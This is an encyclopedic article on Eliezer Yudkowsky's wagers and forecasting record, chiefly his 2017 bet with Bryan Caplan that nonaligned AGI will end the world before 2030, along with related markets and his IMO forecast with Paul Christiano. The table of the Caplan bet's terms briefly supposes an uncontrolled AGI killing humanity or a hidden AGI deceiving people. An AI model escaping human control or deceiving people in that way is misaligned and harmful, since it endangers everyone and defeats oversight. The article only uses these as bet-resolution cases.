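# Eliezer Yudkowsky's bets and forecasting record, including his extinction bet with Bryan Caplan

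## Yudkowsky's public forecasts and his smaller bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small research organisation in Berkeley, California, and started LessWrong, the discussion site where several of his bets began. He expects that people will eventually build superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at every kind of thinking, and that it will kill everyone if they build it by present methods. *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, gives the usual summary of his view, which is that without breakthroughs in AI safety, every human will die soon after smarter-than-human AI arrives, so the world should halt AI progress until it can continue safely. He also argued for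 a fast takeoff, or "foom", in a debate with the economist Robin Hanson that began in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reproduces his own summary of that position, in which one AI would pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or hours. He has mostly declined to say when any of this will happen.

Yudkowsky's silence on dates annoys some forecasters. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 (2022) complained that Yudkowsky mocked the users of Metaculus, a site that collects and scores probability estimates, while publishing no estimates of his own. One commenter, adamShimi, replied that Yudkowsky thinks the evidence is too thin to fix a date but good enough for claims about what will happen. Jotto999 answered that a very unsure forecaster should give a wide spread of dates, and that giving none hides the uncertainty. Another commenter, lc, thought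 that people who warn of extinction have nothing to gain from giving a public date, since nobody would survive to credit a correct one and a wrong one would make them look like cranks. The main exception to Yudkowsky's silence is his bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, which has a deadline of 2030. His other bets mostly concern physics, prizes, elections and UFOs.

### Odds, break-even probability and calibration

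LessWrong's users regard betting as good mental discipline. *Betting*, the site's entry on the subject, argues that a person offered a bet should either take it, expecting to make money, or revise their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable.

The reasoning works because odds imply a probability. Suppose a bettor risks *a* to win *b*, and *p* is the chance that he is right. On average he gains *pb* and loses (1 − *p*)*a*. These amounts are equal when *p* = *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is called the break-even probability. It is 50% at even odds and 99% for someone who risks $99 to win $1. *Prediction market*, an essay on the website of the pseudonymous writer Gwern, gives the example of a share that pays $2 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The share is worth $1, so a buyer at 99 cents profits in the long run and a buyer above $1 loses.

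Taking a bet therefore shows only the minimum probability the bettor assigns to winning. Someone who accepts even odds might think his chances are 51% or 95%.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. Things that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If someone says "70%" and the true rate is 60%, it takes roughly 80 forecasts to distinguish the gap clearly from chance. With five, luck alone will typically move the observed rate by 20 percentage points. Caplan, who had not lost a bet at the time, wrote on Econlib that one win could easily be luck, while ten out of ten almost certainly shows superior judgment. Even that depends on the odds, because a bettor who backs only 95% favourites will win ten in a row about 60% of the time.

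The table lists Yudkowsky's smaller wagers from his side. The fourth column gives the chance of winning he needed to break even.

| Settled | What he backed | His stake against the other side's | Break-even probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | No signal can outrun light | $99 against each $1, up to $20,000 | 99% | Went his way |
| 2014 | No firm evidence of a Higgs boson | $25 against $25 | 50% | Lost |
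| 2016 | Lee Sedol beats AlphaGo | Thousands of dollars, odds unknown | Unknown | Lost |
| 2016 | Donald Trump loses the election | Thousands of dollars, odds unknown | Unknown | Lost |
| 2017 | His novel wins a Hugo Award | $5 against $100 | 4.8% | Lost |
| Due 2028 | Past UFO sightings have ordinary causes | $150,000 against $1,000 | 99.3% | Open |
| No deadline | No unsafe superintelligence leaves the world standing | $1,000 against $10 | 99% | Open |

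### The bets registry

In a comment on Jotto999's post, the user niplav pointed to a public list of LessWrong members' bets and counted two losses for Yudkowsky and no wins. Another user, philh, added that one bet was at even odds and that Yudkowsky had staked 1 against Gwern's 20 on the other. The list, LessWrong's *Bets registry*, shows that these were the Higgs bet and the Hugo bet. Both are separate from the two bets he lost in 2016, so he has lost at least four. Members, including Yudkowsky and Gwern, edit the list by hand, and LessWrong dates its last update to 21 May 2022. It omits the 2016 losses and the 2011 bet on the speed of light, which he won, so it undercounts both his losses and his wins.

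In a November 2009 comment quoted in *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson*, Yudkowsky predicted that physicists would not find the Higgs boson, the particle they expected to see if an unseen field gives other particles their mass. He doubted that modern physics was reliable enough to predict such a field, and he invited anyone who disagreed to offer odds. Rolf Andreassen, then a graduate student in particle physics, bet $25 at even odds. Andreassen would lose if the 2014 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics*, the field's standard reference, reported no signal at five sigma, the usual threshold for a discovery. The bet was off if the Large Hadron Collider never ran. Physicists at the collider announced a five-sigma signal in July 2012.

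One commenter on *Eliezer apparently wrong about higgs boson* thought the loss hardly counted against Yudkowsky, since particle physics is not his subject and he had asked only for even odds. That is fair arithmetically, but even odds were a bad bet if the experts knew what they were doing, and some of them were very sure. The theorist Nima Arkani-Hamed had said he would stake a year's salary on the Higgs or something like it. Yudkowsky was betting on his low opinion of a whole field, which turned out to be right about the Higgs. He seems to have seen the bet as a test of that opinion. In 2012, with the discovery close, he wrote that a Higgs would raise his trust in mainstream physics, and perhaps a little in other academic fields.

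In his bet with Gwern, Yudkowsky bet that *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, the very long fan fiction he was then publishing in instalments, would win the Hugo Award for Best Novel. The Hugos are science fiction prizes that members of the annual Worldcon vote on. Yudkowsky asked for 20-to-1 odds, and Gwern agreed to put up $100 against his $5. The bet covered every Worldcon from 2013 to 2017. The book never won, and Yudkowsky paid the $5.

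His break-even probability here was 5/(5 + 100), or about 4.8%. Somebody who gave the book a 6% chance should have taken the bet and expected to lose it about 94 times in 100, so the loss is weak evidence of bad judgment. Suppose two bettors each give their book a 10% chance, but the true chance is 10% for the first and one in a thousand for the second. The first loses 90% of the time and the second 99.9%, so a loss is only about 1.1 times as likely for the second. A better criticism would be that 4.8% was already too high for a work of fan fiction competing with commercially published novels, and at least one reader at the time put the chance between zero and 5%. A single loss cannot settle that. A bettor whose true chances were exactly at break-even on both registry bets would lose both 48% of the time.

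The registry also holds two open bets. In 2008 a user named Unknown paid Yudkowsky $10. Yudkowsky owes $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI without any attention to making it friendly and the world does not end. He keeps the $10 either way, so he comes out ahead on average if he is right that the chance of having to pay is below 1%. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence, the bet stays open indefinitely and he never has to pay. The other bet, with a user named MixedNuts, is for $100 in 2012 against $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112. It is about whether the Earth will still exist in its current form, with old age, disease, work and natural birth, and with most people not uploaded to computers.

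### The two losses of 2016

Yudkowsky disclosed his larger losses in a blog comment on 17 January 2017, under Caplan's announcement of their bet on the end of the world. He wrote that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 and lost both. One was against AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, in its match with the champion Lee Sedol, which AlphaGo won four games to one in March 2016. The other was against Trump winning the presidency. He did not name the counterparties or give the odds.

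Nobody can work out a break-even probability without the odds, which matter a good deal in judging his two losses. If he backed two 75% favourites, he would lose both about one time in sixteen. If he gave much longer odds, losing both reflects worse on his forecasting.

Yudkowsky added that he had been on the same side as the superforecasters both times. These are volunteers whom the Good Judgment Project, a research programme on prediction, singled out for their unusual accuracy. If he remembers correctly, they made the same mistakes he did, so his losses give no reason to rank him above or below them. Some LessWrong users have since questioned whether the superforecasters did favour Lee Sedol. Opinion had begun to shift towards AlphaGo after it beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015, and if the superforecasters' views shifted too, Yudkowsky lost that bet by disagreeing with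 them.

Yudkowsky had argued for years that AI might advance abruptly, but he lost money on the AlphaGo bet because AI advanced faster than he expected. He has since said that reality turned out to be even further towards his side of the debate with Hanson than he was. This has some merit, since a person can be right about the direction of events and still underestimate their pace. But he is counting a lost bet in favour of his theory, and a sceptic may reasonably ask what result he would have counted against it.

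### Shares on the day of the 2020 low

In the same 2022 discussion, the commenter Peter McCluskey cited as a success the only time he knew of that Yudkowsky had tried to time the stock market. He wrote that Yudkowsky had bought on 23 March 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Jotto999 replied that the example added little to a forecasting record.

Some context makes the purchase look like more than luck. On 17 February, before the crash, Yudkowsky had publicly asked how markets ought to react to an obviously looming pandemic. He also bought against the mood around him. In late March, many people on LessWrong were sure that prices had much further to fall, and anyone who followed them and sold short would have lost badly.

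Still, McCluskey's recollection is weak evidence. It includes no sum, probability or sale date. The exact day must be largely luck, because a purchase a week earlier or later would have rested on the same reasoning and looked much less clever. People also repeat stories about buying at the bottom far more often than stories about buying two weeks too early.

### Neutrinos and UFOs

In his remaining wagers, Yudkowsky bet on the ordinary explanation at very long odds. In September 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled the 730 kilometres from CERN, near Geneva, to their detector in Italy slightly faster than light would have. In the LessWrong thread *Particles break light-speed limit?* (2011), Yudkowsky offered 99-to-1 odds that no information would turn out to travel faster than light, and capped his losses at $20,000. He put his real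 probability of losing below 1%, but did not offer longer odds because he thought anyone willing to bet against him at 999 to 1 would also accept 99 to 1.

Yudkowsky specified that the bet was about cause and effect, though he also guessed that the experiment had some simple flaw. As he understood physics, what happens at a point depends only on its immediate surroundings, and the speed of light determines how large those surroundings are for a given length of time. He proposed cancelling the bet if physicists found that light and neutrinos moved at different speeds but kept a limit on how fast effects can spread. Another user objected that his principle of locality does not by itself imply such a limit, because influences could cross space point by point and still have no top speed.

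One user asked for £1 of the bet, as a hedge against a wager with his father. Another, Kevin, wanted $202, which at 99 to 1 would have used up $19,998 of the $20,000, and a third offered to take $101 if Kevin dropped out. It is unclear whether all of them paid. Yudkowsky was right. Strassler (2012) reported in *Denouement* that investigators had traced the 60-nanosecond discrepancy to a badly screwed-in optical fibre and a drifting clock. Yudkowsky also offered 99 to 1, for up to about $2,000, against the mathematician Edward Nelson's claim to have found a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic. Nelson withdrew the proof within days.

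These successes deserve about as little weight as the Hugo loss, for the same reason. Someone who is right only 90% of the time will usually win a single bet at 99 to 1, as will someone who is right 99.9% of the time. The difference between them shows only over a long series of such bets, where each loss cancels the gains from 99 wins. Most physicists would also have taken Yudkowsky's side of the neutrino bet.

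Yudkowsky made his largest known bet in 2023 with an anonymous LessWrong user, RatsWrongAboutUAP, who thought the site's members were too sure that all UFOs have mundane explanations. The user offered to pay them money immediately. They would owe a much larger sum if, within five years, the community came to think it more likely than not that some sightings had an origin outside the current picture of the world, such as aliens or time travel. Early takers got odds of 50 to 1, as one of them, simon, recalled in a later thread, *Yet more UFO betting put up or shut up*. Yudkowsky joined after the odds had moved, staking $150,000 against $1,000 and limiting the bet to objects spotted before 19 July 2023. He said this was as much as he cared to stake at his level of wealth. The blog post *Eliezer Yudkowsky on Why UFOs are not Aliens* (2023) quotes his argument that visitors who could cross interstellar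 space and wished to stay hidden would watch us with robots the size of bacteria and would not need to fly around in large visible craft.

He gains on average if the chance of paying out is below two-thirds of 1%. The bet depends on what people come to believe, which makes it somewhat safer than it looks. A person who reasons consistently cannot expect his own confidence to rise on average. Someone who now gives aliens and the like a chance of *q* should therefore see at most a 2*q* chance of ever reaching 50%, so a current estimate of one-third of 1% is low enough to justify the odds. He also keeps the $1,000 if aliens are real but remain unproven at the deadline.

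A commenter in the later thread doubted that anyone can estimate such probabilities so precisely. An error of a few percentage points hardly matters in a bet at even money, but at 150 to 1 it turns a good bet into a terrible one. Another noted that winning $1,000 would barely matter to someone who owns $150,000, while losing the $150,000 could ruin him. The stake is therefore good evidence that Yudkowsky meant what he said. If he wins in July 2028, the win will be poor evidence of unusual foresight, because the early takers who accepted 50 to 1 will have won on the same question.

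## The bet with Bryan Caplan that AI will end the world before 2030

In January 2017, Caplan bet Yudkowsky that AI would not end the world before 2030. Yudkowsky could not collect his winnings if the world ended, so Caplan paid him $100 in advance by PayPal. Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, unless nonaligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) ends the world before 1 January 2030, Greenwich time. The bet defines AGI as AI at human level or above, and nonaligned as not under human control.

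Yudkowsky had earlier proposed a way to bet on the apocalypse, which Maxwell outlines in *2007 Articles/Summaries*. Someone who expects the apocalypse in 2030 pays X dollars a year until 2020 to someone who expects it in 2020. If the world still exists then, the second person pays back 2X dollars a year until 2030. Yudkowsky hoped that a market in such contracts would show when people expected the world to end. Robin Hanson objected that it would mostly show interest rates, and Yudkowsky later agreed that the idea did not work. Hanson's objection is also a problem for the bet with Caplan.

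### The small print

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan published them. The world counts as having ended if no biological humans are left on the surface of the Earth and an AGI outside human control is diverting most of humanity's "cosmic endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment is everything in space that our descendants might one day reach and use. If the outcome is ambiguous, a third party they both accept will decide. That person must give most weight to what is happening to the endowment, because Yudkowsky says that is what he cares about. But Caplan wins outright if anyone who has not been uploaded to a computer is still walking around on the surface.

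| What happens before 2030 | Who wins | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An uncontrolled AGI kills all but a few thousand people | Caplan | There are still humans on the surface |
| An uncontrolled AGI kills everyone except some people in mines, and takes over the reachable universe for worthless ends | Yudkowsky | Only humans on the surface count |
| Someone uses an AGI he controls to end the world in the way he intended | Caplan | The AGI was under human control |
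| Someone builds an AGI, turns it loose, and it kills everyone and takes the endowment | Yudkowsky | Recklessness does not count as control |
| We are living in a simulation, or a hidden AGI is deceiving us | Caplan | Life looks normal and nobody definitely knows of an AGI |
| A nuclear war without AGI kills everyone | Caplan, in theory | AGI did not do it |
| Caplan dies and the world survives | Caplan's heirs | The debt passes to them |
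| Yudkowsky dies and the world survives | Caplan | Yudkowsky's main heir owes the money if he or she inherited more than $200 from him |

Yudkowsky could therefore be right about much of the danger from AI and still lose the bet. An AGI might seize power in 2028 and keep a few humans alive, kill a billion people and stop there, or kill everyone in February 2030. He would regard any of these as a catastrophe, but Caplan would win. The definition also doesn't clearly cover an AGI that kills everybody with an engineered virus and then breaks down, leaving the rest of the universe alone. The rule about the endowment suggests that Caplan would win in that case.

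Caplan said he would happily have offered the same odds on the world ending from any cause, because he cannot collect if it ends.

### What odds the bet implies

Yudkowsky's break-even probability of doom is below 50%, because he gets his money thirteen years before he has to repay it. Without that delay it would be 50%, since he gains $100 if the world ends and loses a net $100 if it does not.

Suppose the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, is *r* a year. A debt of $200 due in thirteen years is then worth 200/(1 + *r*)^13 today. Yudkowsky pays it only if the world survives, which has probability 1 − *p*. He breaks even when

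(1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)^13 = 100,

which gives *p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13/2. At zero interest that is 50%. At 2% it is about 35%, at 4% about 17%, and at roughly 5.5% it reaches zero, because $100 invested at 5.5% doubles in thirteen years anyway.

Caplan described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. He thought this very likely, though he considered higher rates far more probable than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish studied how expectations about AI should affect interest rates, and noted that real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%, which supports Caplan's view. But they also argued that rates should rise sharply if people come to expect either doom or an AI boom. In one simple calibration, an increase in economic growth from 2% to 30% a year would raise real rates from 3% to 31%. If AI made the world enormously rich, Caplan could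 therefore win the bet but earn much less than he would have by lending his $100 to someone else.

The bet looks less favorable to Caplan when compared with global stocks, which returned about 5% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2022. At that rate, $100 becomes $189 in thirteen years, so the bet would bring him only $11 more, provided that Yudkowsky pays.

### Whether it is only a loan

The economist Scott Sumner commented on Caplan's announcement, asking how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody has to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He thought the bet made sense as a way for two prominent people to put their predictions on record, but was otherwise just a loan.

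A bank loan at a real rate below 5.5% would have been cheaper for Yudkowsky than the bet. Suppose a bank would lend him $100 for thirteen years at a real rate of 3%. He would owe $147 if the world survived and nothing if it ended. Under the bet, he owes Caplan $200 if the world survives and nothing if it ends. His probability of doom affects whether he should borrow at all, but not which lender he should choose. If he could have borrowed below 5.5%, he must have had a reason besides the money to bet with Caplan.

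The break-even formula also assumes that Yudkowsky spends the $100. If he saves it at 2% interest, he will have $129 in 2030 but owe $200, so he will be worse off in any future where money still matters.

Caplan is making an unsecured loan. A commenter named Sam said Caplan should consider the risk that Yudkowsky will not pay, and suspected that this risk was tied to how strongly Yudkowsky believed in the danger from AI. Someone who expects the world to end before 2030 has little reason to save for repayment. Collateral would protect Caplan, but it would defeat the purpose of the bet because Yudkowsky could not use that money before the world ended. Another commenter, Ted Sanders, thought the main uncertainty was whether the two men or their estates would remember to settle. At 2% interest, Caplan can tolerate a total chance of about 35% that he is never paid, which is a comfortable margin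 because Yudkowsky has a public reputation to protect.

The reputational stakes are more lopsided, since nobody would be left to credit Yudkowsky with a win. If ten forecasters each made such a bet on a different catastrophe, and all were correct to put the chance at 50%, anyone alive to check the record would find ten losses and no wins.

Survival would still count against a confident forecast of doom, but only by a limited amount. If Yudkowsky had put the chance of doom at 50% and Caplan at practically zero, then survival was twice as likely on Caplan's view, and an onlooker should double Caplan's credibility relative to Yudkowsky's on this question. If Yudkowsky had put it at 35%, the factor would be about one and a half.

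### Why Yudkowsky made the bet

It is not clear that Yudkowsky had a specific probability in mind. In the comment that disclosed his two lost bets of 2016, he explained that he wanted to exploit Caplan's talent for winning bets and his own for losing them. Caplan had just won three more bets on the American election, which he listed on Econlib. The one that most impressed Yudkowsky was an even-odds bet that Donald Trump would not concede by the Saturday after the vote, which Caplan won because Trump won the election. Yudkowsky asked himself what he would most like Caplan to bet on, and chose the survival of the world. The terms required Caplan to mention in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed and was trying to use Caplan's winning streak to prevent it.

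Yudkowsky also stressed that the origin of the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". He did allow readers to conclude that, when he jokingly imagined what he could get out of Caplan's luck, his intuition was that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

Some commenters took the joke half seriously. Kevin Dick guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's bets really did influence events, making the bet very cheap insurance. Another commenter, posting as blink, made the more useful point that one can't infer much about a man's beliefs from a bet he plainly wants to lose.

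The evidence does not show that Yudkowsky thought doom by 2030 was more likely than not, although Caplan's announcement presents him as someone who fears the "imminent" end of the world. If Yudkowsky had bet purely for profit, 2% interest would imply only that he put the chance above 35%. He says he bet for another reason, so the break-even probability does not set a minimum for his estimate. His remark about intuition does suggest that he found doom before 2030 quite plausible in 2017. In 2021 he wrote that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date for AGI well before 2050, which leaves room for most of the probability to fall after 2030.

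Yudkowsky hoped to exploit Caplan's winning streak, but it may not last until the deadline. According to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Caplan had won 24 bets in a row when he bet that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his economics exams by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on his midterm. Three months later, Caplan reported with "no small dismay" in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 had scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. Commenters already had doubts about the streak in 2017. Sanders thought Caplan's real skill was finding people willing to make bad bets.

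### Other prepaid bets

Yudkowsky's 2008 bet with the user Unknown is also prepaid. Unknown paid him $10, and Yudkowsky must repay a hundred times that if unsafe superintelligence arrives and the world survives, compared with twice what he received in Caplan's bet. In a 2017 comment, Unknown called the 2008 bet more one-sided than Caplan's and thought the main uncertainty was whether superintelligence would ever arrive. The 2008 bet is a better test of Yudkowsky's beliefs because it has no deadline. He has always been surer that unsafe superintelligence would be fatal than that it would come by any particular year, but he loses Caplan's bet if AGI is merely late.

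The largest bet modelled on Caplan's came in 2024. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, on behalf of its supporter Greg Colbourn. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028. Grilo currently wants the money to go to an animal charity. The bet does not depend on the cause of death or the fate of the universe, so it avoids most of the conditions in Yudkowsky's.

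Vasco Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year and worried more about not being repaid. He assumed he could otherwise earn 5% a year in shares, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000 over the 3.67 years of the bet, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 to break even. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and about 90% likely to cause doom if it came. He would break even if the probability of doom were 40% at 5% interest, or 46% at 2%.

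Other users told Colbourn that he had made a bad bargain. One argued that he could borrow €10,000 elsewhere, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that loans against his cryptocurrency cost about 10% a year, with no guarantee that the rate would stay there. He also hoped to more than double his capital if the world survived, and he thought an immediate donation to PauseAI was worth far more than one twice as large in 2028. Colbourn said he also wanted to show how serious he was. The bet is good evidence that he was sincere, but weak evidence of how likely he thought doom was, because someone with his beliefs about investing and donating could take it while thinking doom quite unlikely.

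In 2026 Colbourn took a second bet, this time with Caplan himself. Caplan (2026) explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Colbourn $250 and will receive $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. The payout ratio and deadline are the same as in Yudkowsky's bet, but Colbourn got much worse terms overall because Caplan doubles his money in under four years instead of thirteen. At 2% interest, that raises the probability of doom at which Colbourn breaks even from about 35% to about 46%, and interest rates would have to reach nearly 20% to bring it down to zero. Caplan anticipated this objection, arguing that AI had progressed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, so anyone who believes in doom should now find Caplan's defeat easier to foresee.

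### Whether believers in doom should borrow

Caplan ended his announcement of the second bet by challenging people who expect AI doom. He said he had never met one who was borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thought they obviously would if they took their own view seriously.

The first difficulty is finding a lender. Hardly anyone will make a large unsecured loan that falls due in ten or fifteen years, and a loan against a house or savings gives the borrower extra spending money only if he is prepared to lose them. Colbourn, a prospective lender, was willing to bet as much as $250,000, but someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a contract securing such a bet against a house would not be enforceable.

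Someone who puts the chance of doom by 2030 at 40% also sees a 60% chance of being alive in 2031, and a few luxurious years may not be worth a 60% chance of bankruptcy. Reckless borrowing makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain of doom and can say when it will come, and Yudkowsky has declined to give a date. Many of the people who worry most also care little for luxury and want to prevent the disaster. Colbourn, for example, gave the money from his first bet to a campaign.

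Caplan's argument is stronger when applied to smaller decisions. A person who expects a large chance of doom within ten years should be slower to pay off low-interest debts and should save less for old age. Some people do this, including the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who has said that his family left its student loans unpaid for this reason and that he took the longest loan he could on a car he could have bought with cash. It would be fair to doubt someone who talked of doom in five years but hurried to pay off a low-interest mortgage.

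### Markets on human extinction before 2030

Manifold's users can bet play money, called mana, on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. Caplan's bet works because he paid the pessimist, Yudkowsky, in advance, but nobody does that in these markets. Since YES shares pay out only if everyone is dead, their owners can profit only by selling them at a higher price before then, while NO shares pay out if anyone survives. A trader who cares only about winning mana should therefore sell YES at almost any price, even if he thinks extinction is likely.

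The price of YES stays above zero partly because anyone who bets on NO must wait years to be paid. In September 2024 it was 7%, according to the related questions listed beside Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines by 2030?*. A buyer of NO would have paid 93 mana to receive 100 more than five years later, a return of about 1.4% a year, and could easily have found better uses for the mana. *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform* concludes that such markets "trade more like opinion polls", and a commenter on Kendiukhov's *AI doom markets* called them polls weighted by mana.

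Another version of the question stood at 12% on the same day. Its creator had promised to void it in 2027 and return everyone's stakes, so neither YES nor NO bettors could profit from the outcome. That removes the tilt towards NO, which may explain the higher price. But nobody would lose anything by being wrong either, so the 12% is even closer to a plain opinion poll.

The prices are not always consistent. A user named jack pointed out in the comments on Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030?* that extinction from any cause was trading below extinction from AI, which is impossible if both prices are real probabilities. He also tried to estimate the risk from five Metaculus forecasts, which gave a 50% chance of weak AGI by 2027, 48% for superintelligence within three years of that, 50% for a bad transition, 75% that an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone, and 40% that humanity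 would then die out. Their product is 3.6%, but jack thought the true figure was much higher because the steps are correlated. He also noted that YES bettors could collect their mana if everyone had been uploaded to computers, because the question counts only biological humans.

Traders have better incentives in markets on smaller disasters, because survivors could be paid. In February 2026, traders on Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause at least 1 million deaths?* put the chance of this happening before 2030 at 3%, though only a handful of people had traded. A year earlier, traders on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, which requires all the deaths to fall within three months, put the chance at 5%. One commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, since the reply addresses him by name, thought that in most cases where AI killed that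 many people, it would kill everyone. He thought YES bettors could collect only in the narrow and rather unlikely case where AI killed half a billion people and left Manifold running.

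## The forecast contest with Paul Christiano over the mathematical olympiad

A bet on extinction tests Yudkowsky's views less well than a bet on an earlier, harmless event that he thinks is more likely than other informed people do. In November 2021 he looked for such an event with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI. Both men took the danger from AI seriously but disagreed about how it would arrive. Christiano expected smooth progress, with economic growth speeding up for years before machines overtook people, while Yudkowsky expected life to stay fairly ordinary until a sudden change.

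Yudkowsky and Christiano ended up with one question, whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school pupils. Christiano put the chance at 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. Neither staked any money.

### Why they agreed on only one question

Christiano offered to bet on almost anything Yudkowsky chose. He thought Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break and how far DeepMind was ahead of its rivals. He also thought Yudkowsky was not confident enough that investment in AI would keep growing, or that its profits would come from areas that were already profitable. Yudkowsky replied that Christiano should write down his own view of the next five years, so that Yudkowsky could object to whatever looked wrong.

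Their theories also led to similar forecasts for the near future. Yudkowsky said they would both extrapolate straight lines for as long as there were lines to extrapolate, and that their stories differed mainly near the end. Christiano replied that in that case Yudkowsky should not come back in five years and say the world had turned out as he predicted.

Another difference was that Christiano liked to forecast revenue and investment, while Yudkowsky was more interested in what AI would be able to do. They nearly bet on whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Christiano did not expect them to. Yudkowsky guessed that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before cars could drive themselves everywhere, but he worried that existing self-driving technology might earn $10 billion in some restricted setting, which would settle the bet without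 testing anything he cared about.

Yudkowsky then listed some events that seemed likelier on Christiano's view than on his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a $10 trillion training run for a single AI model, and a world economy that doubles within four years before the world ends. Christiano expected few programmers ever to earn that much, and no such training run until people had already faced the danger from AI. He was happy to bet on growth, and gave more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. But Yudkowsky could hardly win that bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end. Caplan had paid in advance because of the same difficulty. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) wrote that they had also looked for events Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, and had found no clean disagreement that would resolve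 "before the end of days".

### How they arrived at 8% and 16%

Yudkowsky suspected that few people had tried hard to make computers prove theorems, and that the field might advance quickly once somebody did. He said he would not be surprised by a run of shocking headlines in 2023 and an olympiad gold in 2024. Christiano put the chance of gold in 2024 at about 1%, soon raised that to 2%, and gave less than 4% by the end of 2025. The Metaculus forecast at the time was about 8% by 2025, with a median date of 2039. Yudkowsky said his probability was at least 16%, and that he would need to look into it before saying how much higher. He later described this as doubling the Metaculus figure.

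Christiano, who had competed at the 2008 olympiad, checked his intuition by going through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done. Contestants get six problems over two days, each worth seven points. He had assumed that gold nearly always took five full solutions, but found that four were often enough. Gold looked out of reach for the program in four of the ten years, tough but possible in another four, and plausible in two. Since an AI could try every year and needed only one favourable set of problems, he raised his estimate to 8%.

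He put 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the contests, a claim he thought depended less on an easy year. The hardest problem normally meant problem 6, but problem 3 would replace it if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. He made these exceptions because he thought machines would find some kinds of problem much easier than people do.

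One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought 8% and 4% were too close together. He argued that a program could solve geometry problems with brute-force algebra, solve the easier problems in other areas, and win gold in a favorable year without coming close to solving the hardest problem.

### What a win was worth

Christiano scored the contest in bits of epistemic credit. A forecaster earns one bit over a rival by giving twice the probability to what happened, and anyone who follows both should then double his weight relative to the rival's. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn

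log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI did, Christiano would earn

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits,

or about an eighth of a bit, which would raise his relative weight by roughly 10%. The payoffs are so uneven because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano would need nearly eight such wins to make up for one loss. Yudkowsky's break-even probability, counted in bits, was about 11.6%.

Suppose Yudkowsky and Christiano each had $1,000 to bet on their forecasts, and each bet the share that would make his wealth grow fastest in the long run if his own probability were correct. They would trade at 12%, halfway between their estimates, and Yudkowsky would risk about $45 to win $333. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky would have $1,333 and Christiano would have $667.

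One reader thought a doubling was far too much and would have raised Yudkowsky's relative weight by about 5%. Christiano more or less agreed and moved his remark about doubling into a footnote. He pointed out that the contest compared only a few hours of thinking by each man, while readers want to know whose general picture of AI is right. That seems correct. Yudkowsky should get one bit, or a doubling of the odds, for this one forecast, but trust in him on other subjects should change much less.

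Yudkowsky could have gained more by committing to a higher number. Christiano invited him to do so and, after emailing him, decided to treat "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. A forecast of 32% would have gained Yudkowsky two bits if an AI won gold and lost him 0.44 bits otherwise.

### What Christiano promised to conclude

Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a fast (or "hard") takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would give some credit to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and never solved the hardest problems, he would make somewhat smaller changes in the same direction. He would change nothing for a silver or bronze medal, since he thought those much more likely.

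By these numbers, he would have changed his estimates very little if no AI had won gold. His 25% for transformative AI has to be the average of his estimates after a gold and after none, weighted by how likely he thought each was. With an 8% chance of gold, his estimate after none would be (0.25 − 0.08 × 0.40)/0.92, or about 23.7%. The same calculation for a fast takeoff gives 28.3%.

Christiano did not think the contest tested the main disagreement very well. He described it as mostly a test of a single hunch he had about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. The field had attracted little investment and had no long trend to extrapolate, so a jump there would not show that jumps are common in crowded and profitable fields. He also believed that he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods.

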